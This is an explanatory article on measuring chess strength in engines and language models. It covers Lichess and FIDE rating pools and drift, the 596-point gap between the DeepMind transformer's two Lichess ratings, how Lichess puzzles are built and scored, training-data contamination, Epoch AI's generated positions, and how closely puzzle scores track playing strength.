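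Several people have tried to link engine lists to human ratings. Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, uses a rule of thumb in which the scales meet at 2800 and each CCRL point is worth 0.7 FIDE points. This gives Safrad a rating of 1546, while Kaufman estimated 1683 from its games against people. Computer Chess Index (2026) links its own engine list to Lichess ratings by running bots on the site, and finds that 182 points on its list correspond to about 100 on Lichess. It warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

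### Ratings drift over time

Ratings in a pool can also drift while the players' skill stays the same. Suppose a child enters the FIDE list at 1000 and improves quickly. The child takes points from opponents who have not become any worse. If this happens often enough, ratings fall across the pool, which is called deflation. The opposite happens if newcomers enter with ratings that are too high, lose points to established players and then leave.

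The FIDE rating pool has grown from 592 players on the first list in 1971 to nearly half a million today, according to ChessMonitor's *History of FIDE ratings* (2024).

On 1 March 2024, FIDE responded to deflation with a one-off rise for every player rated below 2000:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + 0.40 \times (2000 - R_{\text{old}})$$

A player rated 1000 went up to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700, and one rated 1900 to 1940. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, the increase affected about 350,000 people, or 85% of the list. FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400.

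The players' order stayed the same, but their expected scores against each other changed. Before March 2024, a player rated 1500 had an expected score of 95% against one rated 1000. Afterwards, the same two players were 300 points apart, and the expected score was 85%. About a year later, vladchess argued in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that deflation was continuing.

The change also made older conversion formulas out of date for ratings below 2000. For example, Ferdy's formula converts a Lichess rating of 1500 to 1433 on the 2021 FIDE scale, which becomes 1660 after the 2024 rise. Comparing a program with "a 1600-rated player" is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison specifies which year's scale it uses.

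Engine lists that fit all ratings together do not drift in this way, because they have no running total that newcomers can dilute, but their operators sometimes shift the whole scale. The Swedish list SSDF, which began in the 1980s, lowered its ratings several times to keep them in line with human ones, including by about 70 points in 1989 and 100 in 2000.

### One network, 596 points apart

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which has 270 million parameters and plays without search, earned two different blitz ratings on Lichess. It was rated 2895 in 174 games against people only, and 2299 in a separate run of 228 games, almost all against bots.

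With a gap of 596 points, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-596/400}} \approx 0.97$$

If both ratings were on the same scale, the network at its higher rating would be expected to score 97% against itself at its lower rating. Against an opponent rated 2600, the network should score about 85% if the opponent is a person and about 15% if it is a bot.

This difference is too large to be luck. With 174 and 228 games, and assuming even scores and no draws, the 95% margin of error for the gap between the two ratings is about ±70 points.

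Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations. People resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to win from a winning position. People and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

Resignations probably account for only a small part of the gap. If the network's true rating were 2895, it would be expected to score 97% against bots rated 2299. About 94 of every 100 games would have to turn from wins into draws to bring that score down to 50%. At a more realistic failure rate, with a tenth of its games turning from wins into draws, a 75% score would fall to 70%, lowering its rating by about 44 points. Ruoss and colleagues had also already reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top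 moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

The evidence that the pools are poorly connected is much stronger. In the bot-dominated run, the network played at most ten games against people, fewer than 4.5% of its total. Games between bots cannot correct the general level of bots' ratings, so only the rare games against people connect those ratings to the human scale.

Stockfish is a useful check because it finishes won games and rarely makes tactical mistakes. With 1.5 seconds per move, it earned a Lichess rating of 2940, also mostly against bots. Carlsen had a rating of 3206 there in 2021, in games against people. If the two ratings were comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score 82% against Stockfish, but Stockfish would easily beat any human. At the top of the scale, ratings earned against bots must therefore be at least several hundred points lower than the same players would earn against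 people.

The same pattern was visible on Lichess before the DeepMind study. In the TalkChess thread where Kaufman discussed bot ratings in December 2021, participants said most Stockfish bots were rated near 2600. Another program, Nezh-BOT, was rated 2911. Only 12 of its 264 listed opponents were bots, and its operator said that strong human players usually avoided the Stockfish accounts. Nezh-BOT is very unlikely to have been 300 points stronger than Stockfish, so most of its lead must have come from the opponents it played.

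The size of the mismatch is harder to estimate for a player of the network's strength. Safrad gained about 95 points when Kaufman counted only its games against people, but it is a much weaker program, and its ordinary rating already included many such games. The Stockfish comparison suggests a larger effect among the strongest bots, many of which run Stockfish and keep one another's ratings down.

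The third explanation has some direct support. Ruoss and colleagues had the network's games studied by players of National Master level and above, who found that one tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to bots. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. Against a person, it gave up a piece for an attack that Stockfish evaluates as unsound, but the opponent failed to keep the advantage and blundered six moves later. The masters found the network's style aggressive, which works well against people who cannot calculate every line in a few minutes.

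These games were selected, so they show that the effect exists but not how many points it adds to the gap. The mismatch between the pools probably accounts for several hundred of the 596 points, tactical mistakes for much of the rest, and resignations for the least.

### How to separate the explanations

A poor link between the pools should also affect other programs of similar strength, whereas the other two explanations depend on how this network plays. An experiment could therefore compare the network with reference programs about as strong as it is, such as weakened versions of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero with search. The network and every reference program would play the same number of blitz games against people and against bots, on the same hardware and at the same time control. If the reference programs' ratings were also about 600 points higher against people, the pools would explain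 the whole gap. If their ratings were 400 points higher, the network's own weaknesses would explain the remaining 200 points or so.

The experimenters could measure the effect of resignations by stopping each game once Stockfish had judged it completely won for several moves in a row, and counting it as a win. Applying this rule to games against people and bots would remove the difference in when these opponents resign. The experimenters could start with the 402 games the network has already played and check how often it failed to win such positions.

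Researchers could test the effect of tactical mistakes by running a second version of the network with a short Stockfish search that blocks any move losing a piece. If bots punish such mistakes more than people do, this version should gain more rating points against bots than against people. Researchers could also count the network's blunders in games against bots and games against people, and check how often the opponent's next move exploited them.

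Estimating the difference between two such ratings to within 50 points would take about 370 games in each group, if the network won half its games and lost the other half. It played roughly half that many games against people.

### The anchor carries the problem forward

Since the network's rating against bots anchors the whole tournament scale, the choice between 2299 and 2895 affects every program in the tournament. Other anchors would have given these ratings:

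| Anchor | 270M network | AlphaZero's policy network without search | AlphaZero with search | Stockfish, 1.5 s per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network against bots, 2299 (used) | 2299 | 1777 | 2470 | 2935 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search against bots, 2620 | 2061 | 1539 | 2232 | 2697 |
| Network against people, 2895 | 2895 | 2373 | 3066 | 3531 |

All three rows fit the tournament games equally well, because the gaps between programs are the same. The first row rates AlphaZero with search below the 2500 needed for a grandmaster title, which suggests that this scale should not be compared with human ratings. The third row gives the top programs more plausible ratings on the human scale, but any error in the rating estimated from the network's 174 games against people would affect every rating in the row.

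The second row shows that the choice matters even among ratings earned against bots. Seven other programs have both a Lichess rating and a tournament Elo. The two ratings differ by at most 5 points for each of the two Stockfish versions, but Leela Chess Zero with search is rated 238 points lower on Lichess. It played only 44 games there, but the usual margin of error for that many games is about ±100 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Using several anchors would have made this disagreement visible and reduced the influence of any one of them.

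The language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also has a rating from the bot-dominated pool, 1755 after 181 games. This rating is on a different scale from human ratings, so it doesn't mean the model is as strong as a person rated 1755.

A comparison with Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, has a similar weakness. The smallest network was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz and 1539 in this variant. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it played worse because the positions were unfamiliar. That is probably part of the reason for the lower rating, but Lichess rates the variant in a separate pool, so the 515-point difference doesn't directly measure how much worse the network played.

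### What "grandmaster level" can mean

To become a grandmaster, a person needs a FIDE rating of 2500 and strong results in slow tournament games. The network has no FIDE rating, but Ferdy's formula converts its Lichess rating of 2895 to 2597, and *From Lichess to the Board* gives 2600. Its Lichess rating is therefore typical of people about 100 points above the grandmaster threshold. Allowing for twice Ferdy's typical error of 159 points in either direction, the FIDE range for a person with that Lichess rating would be roughly 2280 to 2915.

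Even this range is accurate only if the network would gain as much from slower games as people do. It needs about 57 milliseconds to evaluate a position's legal moves and would choose the same move if it had two hours. Its human opponents would play better with more time, so its rating in tournament chess would probably be lower than these conversions suggest.

A rating of 2500 on the scale set by games against bots has no established connection to the grandmaster title. An engine rated 2500 ranks 381st on CCRL's blitz list, although the older rule of thumb would make it about as strong as a person with a FIDE rating of 2590. Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim of grandmaster-level play to games against humans. More precisely, the network performed like a grandmaster in online blitz against people who were willing to play a bot.

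## What does a chess puzzle score measure?

A rating from games depends on the opponents, as the network with two very different Lichess ratings showed. A puzzle score avoids this problem because every solver gets the same positions, but it depends on how those positions were chosen, how difficult they are, and what counts as a correct answer.

### How Lichess makes a puzzle

Most puzzle tests of AI systems use positions from Lichess, which takes them from real games. According to its dataset page *chess puzzles* (2026), Lichess went through 300 million games already analysed by computer, then used Stockfish to re-examine the interesting positions, searching 40 million positions for each. This took more than 50 years of processor time. The collection held 5.68 million puzzles in January 2026 and has since passed 6.35 million.

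In one Lichess puzzle, Black's king has just captured a knight. The solver plays White and must capture a pawn with the queen, giving check, and then checkmate with the queen after the king retreats. Lichess stores the position from before Black's capture, so the test software has to play that capture first. If it skips this step, the solver has to choose a move for Black instead of White.

Each Lichess puzzle is meant to have only one good answer. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) describes how the site checks this, because the same method was used to train the paper's puzzle-writing network. Stockfish first looks for a forced checkmate within 15 moves. If it finds one, the solver's line must be the only one that leads to mate. Otherwise, the best move's winning chances must exceed the second-best move's by 0.7 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain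 win), which equals 35 percentage points of win probability. The program then plays the best move and Stockfish's reply, and repeats the check at the solver's next turn, extending the solution for as long as the solver has only one good move.

Requiring a 35-point gap in win probability excludes some positions where one move is clearly better. If the best move wins a queen and the second-best wins a knight, the win probabilities are about 96% and 75%, a gap of only about 21 points. Feng and colleagues used a looser threshold of 0.5, but still found a unique solution in only about 4% of positions from ordinary Lichess games.

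Lichess makes an exception for mates in one. Several moves may give checkmate, and any of them solves the puzzle.

### What the selection leaves out

The uniqueness check favours tactics, meaning short forced sequences that win material or give checkmate. The counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* show how strongly:

| Type of puzzle | Share of the collection |
|---|---|
| Ends in checkmate | 31% |
| Gains an advantage worth at least six pawns | 38% |
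| Gains an advantage worth two to six pawns | 30% |
| Saves a draw or a balanced position | 0.7% |
| Includes a quiet move | 4% |

A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat to capture. Such moves make up much of an ordinary game, but they rarely stand out enough from the alternatives to become puzzle solutions. Castling, which players do in most games, appears in only 2,652 of 6.35 million puzzles.

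Even among tactical puzzles, few have counter-intuitive solutions. Feng and colleagues measured how counter-intuitive a solution is, based mainly on how deep Stockfish must search to find it. Only 2.1% of Lichess puzzles passed their threshold.

Puzzles also leave out choices among several good moves. One small network that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved 83% of puzzles completely, but it picked Stockfish's top move in only 63% of ordinary positions. Its other moves weren't necessarily blunders, because Stockfish may rate one of two good moves higher by only a few hundredths of a pawn. But two players could get the same puzzle score even if one's second choices are harmless and the other's slowly ruin the position.

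The solver also knows that a solution exists. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave every language model the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Nobody tells a player during a game that a winning combination has become available. A solver can keep looking at checks, captures and sacrifices until one works, whereas a player who did this on every move would waste a lot of time and might convince themselves that an unsound attack works. Lichess adjusts for even much smaller hints, awarding fewer rating points for a puzzle when it shows the solver the theme, such as a fork.

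### What counts as solved

Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every move matches the solution. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a set of chess tests for language models, uses the same rule. Lesort and colleagues also use it, but they ask about each position in a solution separately, so a model that gets the first move wrong still sees the correct position for the second. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asks for only one move per position in its *Chess Puzzles* test (2025).

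These rules can give very different scores. If a solver finds 95% of moves and its errors are independent, its chance of solving a three-move puzzle is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

The difference grows as accuracy falls:

| Accuracy per move | Two-move puzzles | Three-move puzzles | Five-move puzzles | Lichess mix of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 61% |
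| 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% | 34% |

The last column uses the actual collection, in which 15% of puzzles need one move from the solver, 51% need two, 26% need three and 8% need four or more (counted here as four). A model that finds 60% of moves could therefore score 60% under one rule and 34% under another.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A solver who understands the idea behind a combination will usually get all of its moves right, so mistakes tend to occur in the same puzzles. A solver with 95% accuracy on each of three moves could solve anywhere from 85% of puzzles, if no puzzle contained more than one error, to 95%, if every error occurred in the same puzzles.

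The moves in a solution also differ in difficulty. Lesort and colleagues found that models were often most accurate on the last move, especially in five-move puzzles. By then the combination is nearly over, while the first move requires seeing the whole line. Averaging accuracy over all moves therefore makes a model look better than scoring only the first move would. But a first-move test gives full credit to a solver who plays a promising check without knowing how to continue.

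Some tests accept more than one move. In a separate task with 1,000 positions from games between language models, Liu and colleagues accept any of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves. This rule suits ordinary positions better than requiring an exact match, but it ignores how much the moves differ in strength. The second-best move in a puzzle-like position would count as correct even if it lost a rook, and the fourth-best move in a quiet position would count as wrong even if it were about as good as the first.

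Another option is to measure how much worse each move is than the best one, as Lesort and colleagues did on their longer puzzles. They calculated this loss by subtracting Stockfish's evaluation of the model's move from its evaluation of the best move. The median loss for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was 30 centipawns, or 0.3 pawns. Its mean loss was 19,117 centipawns, because missing a checkmate or choosing an illegal move can count as a loss of up to 200,000. The median is therefore more useful here. The five other models they compared this way ranked in the same order by median loss, accuracy per position and whole puzzles solved.

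Exact matching, which compares the model's move with the stored move, can mark a correct checkmate wrong. Mates in one make up 14% of the Lichess collection, and some have several correct answers, but the file stores only one. The other mates are marked wrong unless the test software also checks whether the game is over.

Lichess once had puzzles with several acceptable moves. Solvers could get the message "good move but you could do better", or fail a puzzle by playing a mate in three when there was a mate in two. Lichess later switched to puzzles with only one acceptable solution, which are easier to mark but cover fewer kinds of position.

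### Puzzle ratings and the difficulty mix

Lichess rates puzzles with Glicko-2, the same method it uses for players. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, each attempt counts as a game between the solver and the puzzle. A successful attempt raises the solver's rating and lowers the puzzle's, while a failed attempt raises the puzzle's. Solvers with a puzzle rating of 1800 therefore get a puzzle rated 1800 right about half the time.

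These ratings are fairly rough for individual puzzles. A typical puzzle has a rating deviation of about 75 points, even after tens of thousands of attempts, so its 95% interval is about 150 points either way. Lichess' dataset page lists the queen checkmate described earlier at 1575 after 674 attempts and 1661 after 690. Much of this error should cancel out in a test with hundreds of puzzles.

A shift in ratings across the whole collection would not cancel out. SayChess' *Are Chess Improvers Causing a Lichess Tactic Rating Deflation?* compared the ratings of more than a thousand popular puzzles with their ratings in December 2021. Puzzles rated between 1500 and 1600 in 2021 had fallen by about 125 points on average, while those near the bottom of the rating range had risen slightly. SayChess suggests several causes, including better solvers, cheating, and people practising one theme at a time.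 Some of the change may also be regression to the mean, since puzzles whose 2021 ratings were too high by chance would tend to fall. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who sorts puzzles by rating should give the date of the ratings.

The mix of ratings has a large effect on accuracy. Under the Elo formula, a solver rated 2000 has these chances:

| Puzzle rating | Chance of solving it |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 99.7% |
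| 1500 | 95% |
| 2000 | 50% |
| 2500 | 5% |

On a test where 90% of the puzzles are rated 1000 and the rest 2500, this solver would score 90%. If the proportions were reversed, the same solver would score 15%.

Scores from different puzzle sets are therefore hard to compare. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000 puzzles, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much newer model, solved 55.4% of Lesort and colleagues' 559 test puzzles. This doesn't show that the older model is better. Lesort and colleagues deliberately included many hard puzzles. In their set, 43% are rated 2000 or higher, compared with 17 of the first hundred puzzles on Lichess' dataset page. The older model was also given the moves of the whole game, while the newer one was given only the current position and a list of legal moves.

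An evaluator can report accuracy separately for each band of puzzle ratings. Readers can then compare two tests with different mixes of easy and hard puzzles band by band, provided that both tests use the same scoring rule and puzzles of similar length.

### How solve rates fall for language models

Lichess puzzle ratings measure how hard a puzzle is for people, and different puzzles may be hard for a language model. Lesort and colleagues checked this by grouping their puzzles into 200-point rating bands and measuring how often the models solved the puzzles in each band. The models solved higher-rated puzzles less often, but their solve rates fell more slowly than the Elo formula predicts.

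They express the fall in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the Elo formula, raising a puzzle's rating by 200 points multiplies the odds of solving it by

$$10^{-200/400} \approx 0.316$$

For the language models, the figure was 0.72 on puzzles of one or two moves and 0.45 on puzzles of three to five moves. For a solver who starts with a 50% chance, those multipliers give:

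| Increase in puzzle rating | Elo formula | Models, one or two moves | Models, three to five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 24% | 42% | 31% |
| 400 points | 9% | 34% | 17% |
| 600 points | 3% | 27% | 8% |

The two columns for the models don't isolate the effect of length, because all the puzzles of one or two moves were rated below 2000 and all the longer ones 2000 or higher. The solve rate may fall faster among the longer puzzles because of their length, their higher ratings, or both.

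Some of the slow decline may also come from pooling models of different strengths. Suppose half the models solve puzzles exactly like a player rated 1000, and the other half like a player rated 2000. Their combined solve rate would be 53% on puzzles rated 1400 and 47% on puzzles rated 1600. The odds of solving a puzzle would be multiplied by only 0.79 between those ratings, even though every model followed the Elo curve perfectly. Lesort and colleagues pooled results within each band, and their models ranged from 6% to 55% in overall accuracy, so this effect could be substantial.

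The Elo curve predicts the overall score of Gemini 3.5 Flash better than that of the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved about half of the puzzles rated near 1980. A solver following the Elo curve from that point would solve about 58% of the whole test set, and the model solved 55%. Flash Lite solved about half of the puzzles rated near 955. The curve predicts about 20% overall from that point, but the model scored 26%, so it must have solved more of the hard puzzles than a person with the same halfway point would.

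Misread positions and badly formatted answers could explain part of the remaining difference. A person who can solve a puzzle rated 2000 will almost never fail one rated 800. A language model that loses track of a piece can fail either, which lowers its score on easy puzzles and flattens the curve. Models may also recognise some patterns that people find difficult.

The halfway point is a convenient summary, but it isn't a playing rating. A puzzle rating comes from a pool of solvers and puzzles, and no games connect that pool to the pools of people who play each other. Gemini 3.5 Flash could solve half the puzzles rated 1980 and still play much better or worse than a person rated 1980. To win a game, a player must reach a good position, notice when there is something to find, and avoid serious mistakes for dozens of moves. Lesort and colleagues warn against reading puzzle ratings as playing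 strength. When they had models play short games, prompts that had raised puzzle scores brought no clear improvement.

Their results also don't show the best that language models could do in 2026. They mostly chose inexpensive models and set the reasoning effort to low where they could.

### Have the models seen the answers?

Lichess puts its puzzles in the public domain, and anyone can download them with their solutions. A language model trained on large amounts of internet text may have seen some of them.

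Ruoss and colleagues could measure this overlap because they built their own training set. It contained 133 of their 10,000 puzzle positions (1.33%), compared with 14.7% of ordinary test positions. Even if their largest network had solved all 133 puzzles from memory, removing them would lower its accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.3%. The overlap covers only the starting positions, not the full solutions.

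This result doesn't carry over to general language models, because outsiders usually can't search their training data. Liu and colleagues argue that chess has too many possible positions for contamination to be much of a concern. That is reasonable for new games, but their puzzle test uses 1,008 puzzles from the public Lichess database. Lesort and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen their puzzles and provide software for building new sets from more recent games.

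New puzzles would also allow a direct test for memorisation. An evaluator could compare a model's accuracy on old puzzles with its accuracy on puzzles from games played after its training data ends, matching the two sets for rating, length and theme. If the model did much better on the old set, it had probably seen some of the answers. People would need to attempt the new puzzles enough times to make their ratings reliable, but Lichess expects this to take only days because its users make about three million attempts a day.

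### Epoch AI's generated positions

Epoch AI avoided public puzzles by generating 100 new positions. Its program plays the first six moves for each side at random, so the game quickly leaves known openings. Stockfish then plays both sides at a randomly chosen strength. After the game, Stockfish at full strength looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed.

The program discards a position if the best move captures an undefended piece or uses a less valuable piece to capture a more valuable one. These filters remove many of the simplest tactics. About five simulated games produce one usable position.

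The model gets the position as a FEN line and submits one move, which must match the stored answer. It can use up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. Strong human players also miss many answers.

The positions have no puzzle ratings, because no large group of people has tried to solve them. Epoch says only that they range from "somewhat straightforward to somewhat difficult". A score of 40% on these positions therefore can't be placed on the Lichess curve or compared directly with 40% on a set of Lichess puzzles.

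In October 2026, Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the test and gave it a "Verified" verdict, but also found some problems. The first version used a language model to extract each answer from the response, which went wrong in a negligible number of cases. More seriously, several versions of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, so their scores partly measured whether they finished within budget. Token budgets also varied between runs recorded under the same version number.

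Epoch released version 2 on 14 October 2026 and retested every model it could. The software now compares the submitted move directly with the answer. If a response reaches the model's own length limit, the software prompts the model to continue. If the model uses up its budget, the software prompts it to answer immediately with the lowest reasoning effort. Content filters, which had also caused missing answers, blocked only 25 of 14,800 responses in the new runs. Epoch also published its code and a list of changes between versions.

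Epoch describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and no longer shows the old ones. It couldn't establish which version of Stockfish had produced the answers. Anyone can check the answers with a current engine, but the original selection can't be reproduced exactly.

With only 100 positions, the test also can't distinguish models of similar ability. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±4 for Lesort and colleagues' 559 test puzzles and ±1 for Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000. Running a model several times reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from having so few positions.

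The positions may also stop being new to the models. Epoch has published logs of models' answers, so future training data could include both the positions and attempts to solve them. Epoch can replace the positions by running the generator again, and could get a set of 1,000 from roughly 5,000 simulated games.

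## How closely do puzzle scores follow playing strength?

Stronger players generally solve more puzzles. Among programs that researchers have tested for both playing strength and puzzle solving, the stronger of any two had the higher puzzle score if their ratings were at least 300 points apart. Puzzle scores are a less reliable way to rank players who are closer in strength, and improving at puzzles doesn't always mean playing better.

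### People

Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, measured chess skill with a fixed test instead of games. They gave their Amsterdam Chess Test to 259 players at a Dutch tournament in 1998. The players' national ratings ran from 1169 to 2629.

In the main task, players had 30 seconds to find White's best move. The public dataset, *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data*, has 40 such positions: 20 tactical, 10 positional and 10 from endgames. Lichess puzzles mostly leave out positional play. Players also predicted the moves of a real game, recalled which piece had stood on a given square, answered questions about chess knowledge and filled in a questionnaire about motivation.

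Van der Maas and Wagenmakers compared the results with the players' Elo ratings over ten years centred on 1998. bjbalas (2024), in *Science of Chess*, describes the correlations as generally good, though they varied between tasks. Choosing a move was the most useful task for estimating strength, and the memory task was noticeably less useful. Tactical and positional skill were also correlated in these players, which helps explain why a tactics test can measure people's overall playing strength.

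Puzzle scores followed players' ratings more closely when they took answer speed into account, especially on easy positions. Most tournament players solve easy positions, so accuracy alone on them does little to distinguish stronger players from weaker ones.

Correlations like these depend heavily on how much the players differ. If a test estimates ratings with a typical error of *e* points, and the players' ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation is roughly

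$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{e^2}{s^2}}$$

If puzzle scores predict ratings with an error of 150 points, the correlation is 0.80 in a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 250 but only 0.47 in a group with a standard deviation of 170, even though the test is equally precise in both. Puzzle scores can therefore correlate highly with ratings across a group that includes beginners and grandmasters, yet predict ratings poorly within a single club.

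Two psychologists at the University of Düsseldorf, Birk Diedenhofen and Jochen Musch, used positions from the Amsterdam test to build an online rating estimator called Elo-Meter. ChessBase's *Elo meter the test that calculates your Elo* (2021) describes how it works. It has 76 positions, some of which give credit for a second-best or third-best move. The underlying model gives a player of ability *θ* this chance of solving a position:

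$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *b* is the position's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the position separates stronger players from weaker ones. The Elo formula is the special case in which *a* is the same for every position. When *a* can vary, a position that strong and weak players solve almost equally often has little influence on the estimate. Diedenhofen and Musch then used the 259 Dutch players to convert ability into a rating.

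Elo-Meter also gives a 95% interval, which most puzzle tests do not. ChessBase's reviewer, whose last FIDE rating of 2149 was more than a decade old, thought the result was too high. One person's result is weak evidence about the method, but the conversion does depend on a sample from 1998.

Epoch AI tested five people on its generated positions, giving each of them 20 chosen at random:

| Player | Rating | Solved | Average time per puzzle |
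|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

The first four ratings are on the US Chess scale. Player D's score covers only 19 puzzles, because Epoch accidentally showed this player an engine's solution to the other one.

Players A and B solved the same number of puzzles, but A's expected score in games against B is 89%. Player C solved five fewer puzzles than B despite being rated 230 points higher. With only 20 puzzles, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the results fit either a close or a weak relationship between puzzle scores and ratings. They mainly show that the positions are hard even for strong players.

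A puzzle score may hide a difference in strength when players can take as long as they like. Player A took two minutes per puzzle, while D and E took more than six. Epoch set no time limit, so slower players could narrow the gap in scores somewhat by thinking for longer than the clock would allow in most games.

### Test suites for engines

Early engine developers wanted a test like this because their machines had few chances to play strong humans, so they needed another way to forecast a rating on the human scale (Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*).

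Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published the best-known early test in 1982. It has 24 positions, with two minutes for each. In the version for human players, described in Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the player lists up to four moves in order of preference. The player gets a full point if the best move is listed first, half a point if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth. A table converts the total into a rating range. For example, 9 to 12 points corresponds to 2000–2199, and 13 to 16 points to 2200–2399.

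About a decade later, Benn and Kopec, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, gave the test to six commercial programs. Four of them also had ratings on the Swedish list, which came from hundreds of games each:

| Program | Tactical positions (of 12) | Strategic positions (of 12) | Rating from the test | Swedish rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_Chess | 12 | 3 | 2300 | 2127 |
| Zarkov 2.5 | 10 | 3 | 2200 | 2018 |
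| CM3000 | 8 | 5 | 2200 | 1938 |
| Excel 68000 | 8 | 4.25 | 2150 | 1915 |

The test ratings are 173 to 262 points higher than the Swedish ratings. Benn and Kopec weren't worried, because the order was the same and a new conversion table would correct the excess. Lowering all four test ratings by 213 points would bring each within 50 points of its Swedish rating. But the test couldn't distinguish Zarkov from CM3000, and with only four programs, random ratings would match its order one time in twelve.

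The breakdown by type of position is more informative than the total. M_Chess solved every tactical position but only a quarter of the strategic ones, for a total of 15. A person could also reach 15 by solving eight tactical and seven strategic positions, and the conversion table would treat the two as equal even though they would be very different players. Benn and Kopec also suspected that some programmers had tuned their programs on the test, whose positions had been public for ten years.

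Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, thought 24 positions were too few, and a rough calculation supports them. For a program that solves about 60% of such positions, the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 test points out of 24, which is more than the 4 test points that cover a 200-point rating band.

Larger or more elaborate tests had other problems. Lang and Smith describe one by Nielsen that predicted the Swedish ratings of 46 computers with a typical error of only about 80 points. But its formula was fitted to ordinary programs, and its prediction for Deep Thought, by far the strongest machine of its day, was 379 points too low.

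Frédéric Louguet's LCT II test of 1994 had 14 positional, 12 tactical and 9 endgame positions, with ten minutes for each, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *LCT II*. Faster solutions earned more points. According to the test's FAQ, which Corbit (2001) reposted in *LCT II info*, the result was a good approximation of a program's international Elo rating. But LCT II and two similar tests gave the research program DarkThought ratings of 2610, 2521 and 2720. Because these ratings differ by as much as 199 points, the choice of test could have changed which of two programs 100 points apart was rated higher.

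Games between programs avoid most of these problems, and they became easy to run once computers could play them unattended. A thousand games against opponents of known strength give a rating with a margin of error of about ±22 points, without relying on a conversion table that can go out of date. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* page now says that success on test positions may indicate particular skills but doesn't necessarily correlate with playing strength.

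Test suites remained in use mainly for finding weaknesses in chess programs. The Strategic Test Suite, which jomega describes in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, has 100 positions for each of 15 themes, such as open files and knight outposts. A low score on one theme shows a programmer what to improve, which a rating can't do. A later formula converts even this suite's score into a rating.

### Eleven modern programs

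Ruoss and colleagues provide the best modern comparison because they tested eleven programs in the same tournament and on the same 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Here, "policy network" and "value network" mean programs that play without search, using only one part of AlphaZero's or Leela's network.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Puzzles missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% | fewer than 5 |
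| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% | 40 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 20 |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% | 440 |
| Leela value network | 2418 | 95.9% | 410 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 460 |
| Leela policy network | 2292 | 88.6% | 1,140 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% | 550 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 1,110 |
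| AlphaZero value network | 1992 | 82.0% | 1,800 |
| AlphaZero policy network | 1777 | 56.1% | 4,390 |

Eleven programs make 55 pairs, and in 51 of them the program with the higher Elo also solved more puzzles. Rank correlations measure this kind of agreement and are 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, is 0.85. Spearman's correlation, based on the difference between each program's two ranks, is 0.95.

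These figures are high partly because the programs differ so much in strength. Of the 55 pairs, 33 are rated at least 300 points apart, and in all of those the higher-rated program also has the higher puzzle score. The four pairs where rating and puzzle score disagree are all among the other 22. For the five programs rated between 2250 and 2500, tau falls to 0.6.

Programs of the same family, such as the three transformers or the two versions of Stockfish, always rank in the same order on both measures, so all four disagreements are between families. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a better guide to whether a developer's new network is stronger than the old one than to whether it is stronger than another developer's. Ruoss and colleagues give a similar warning about their own table, since the families differ in training, in input and in whether they search.

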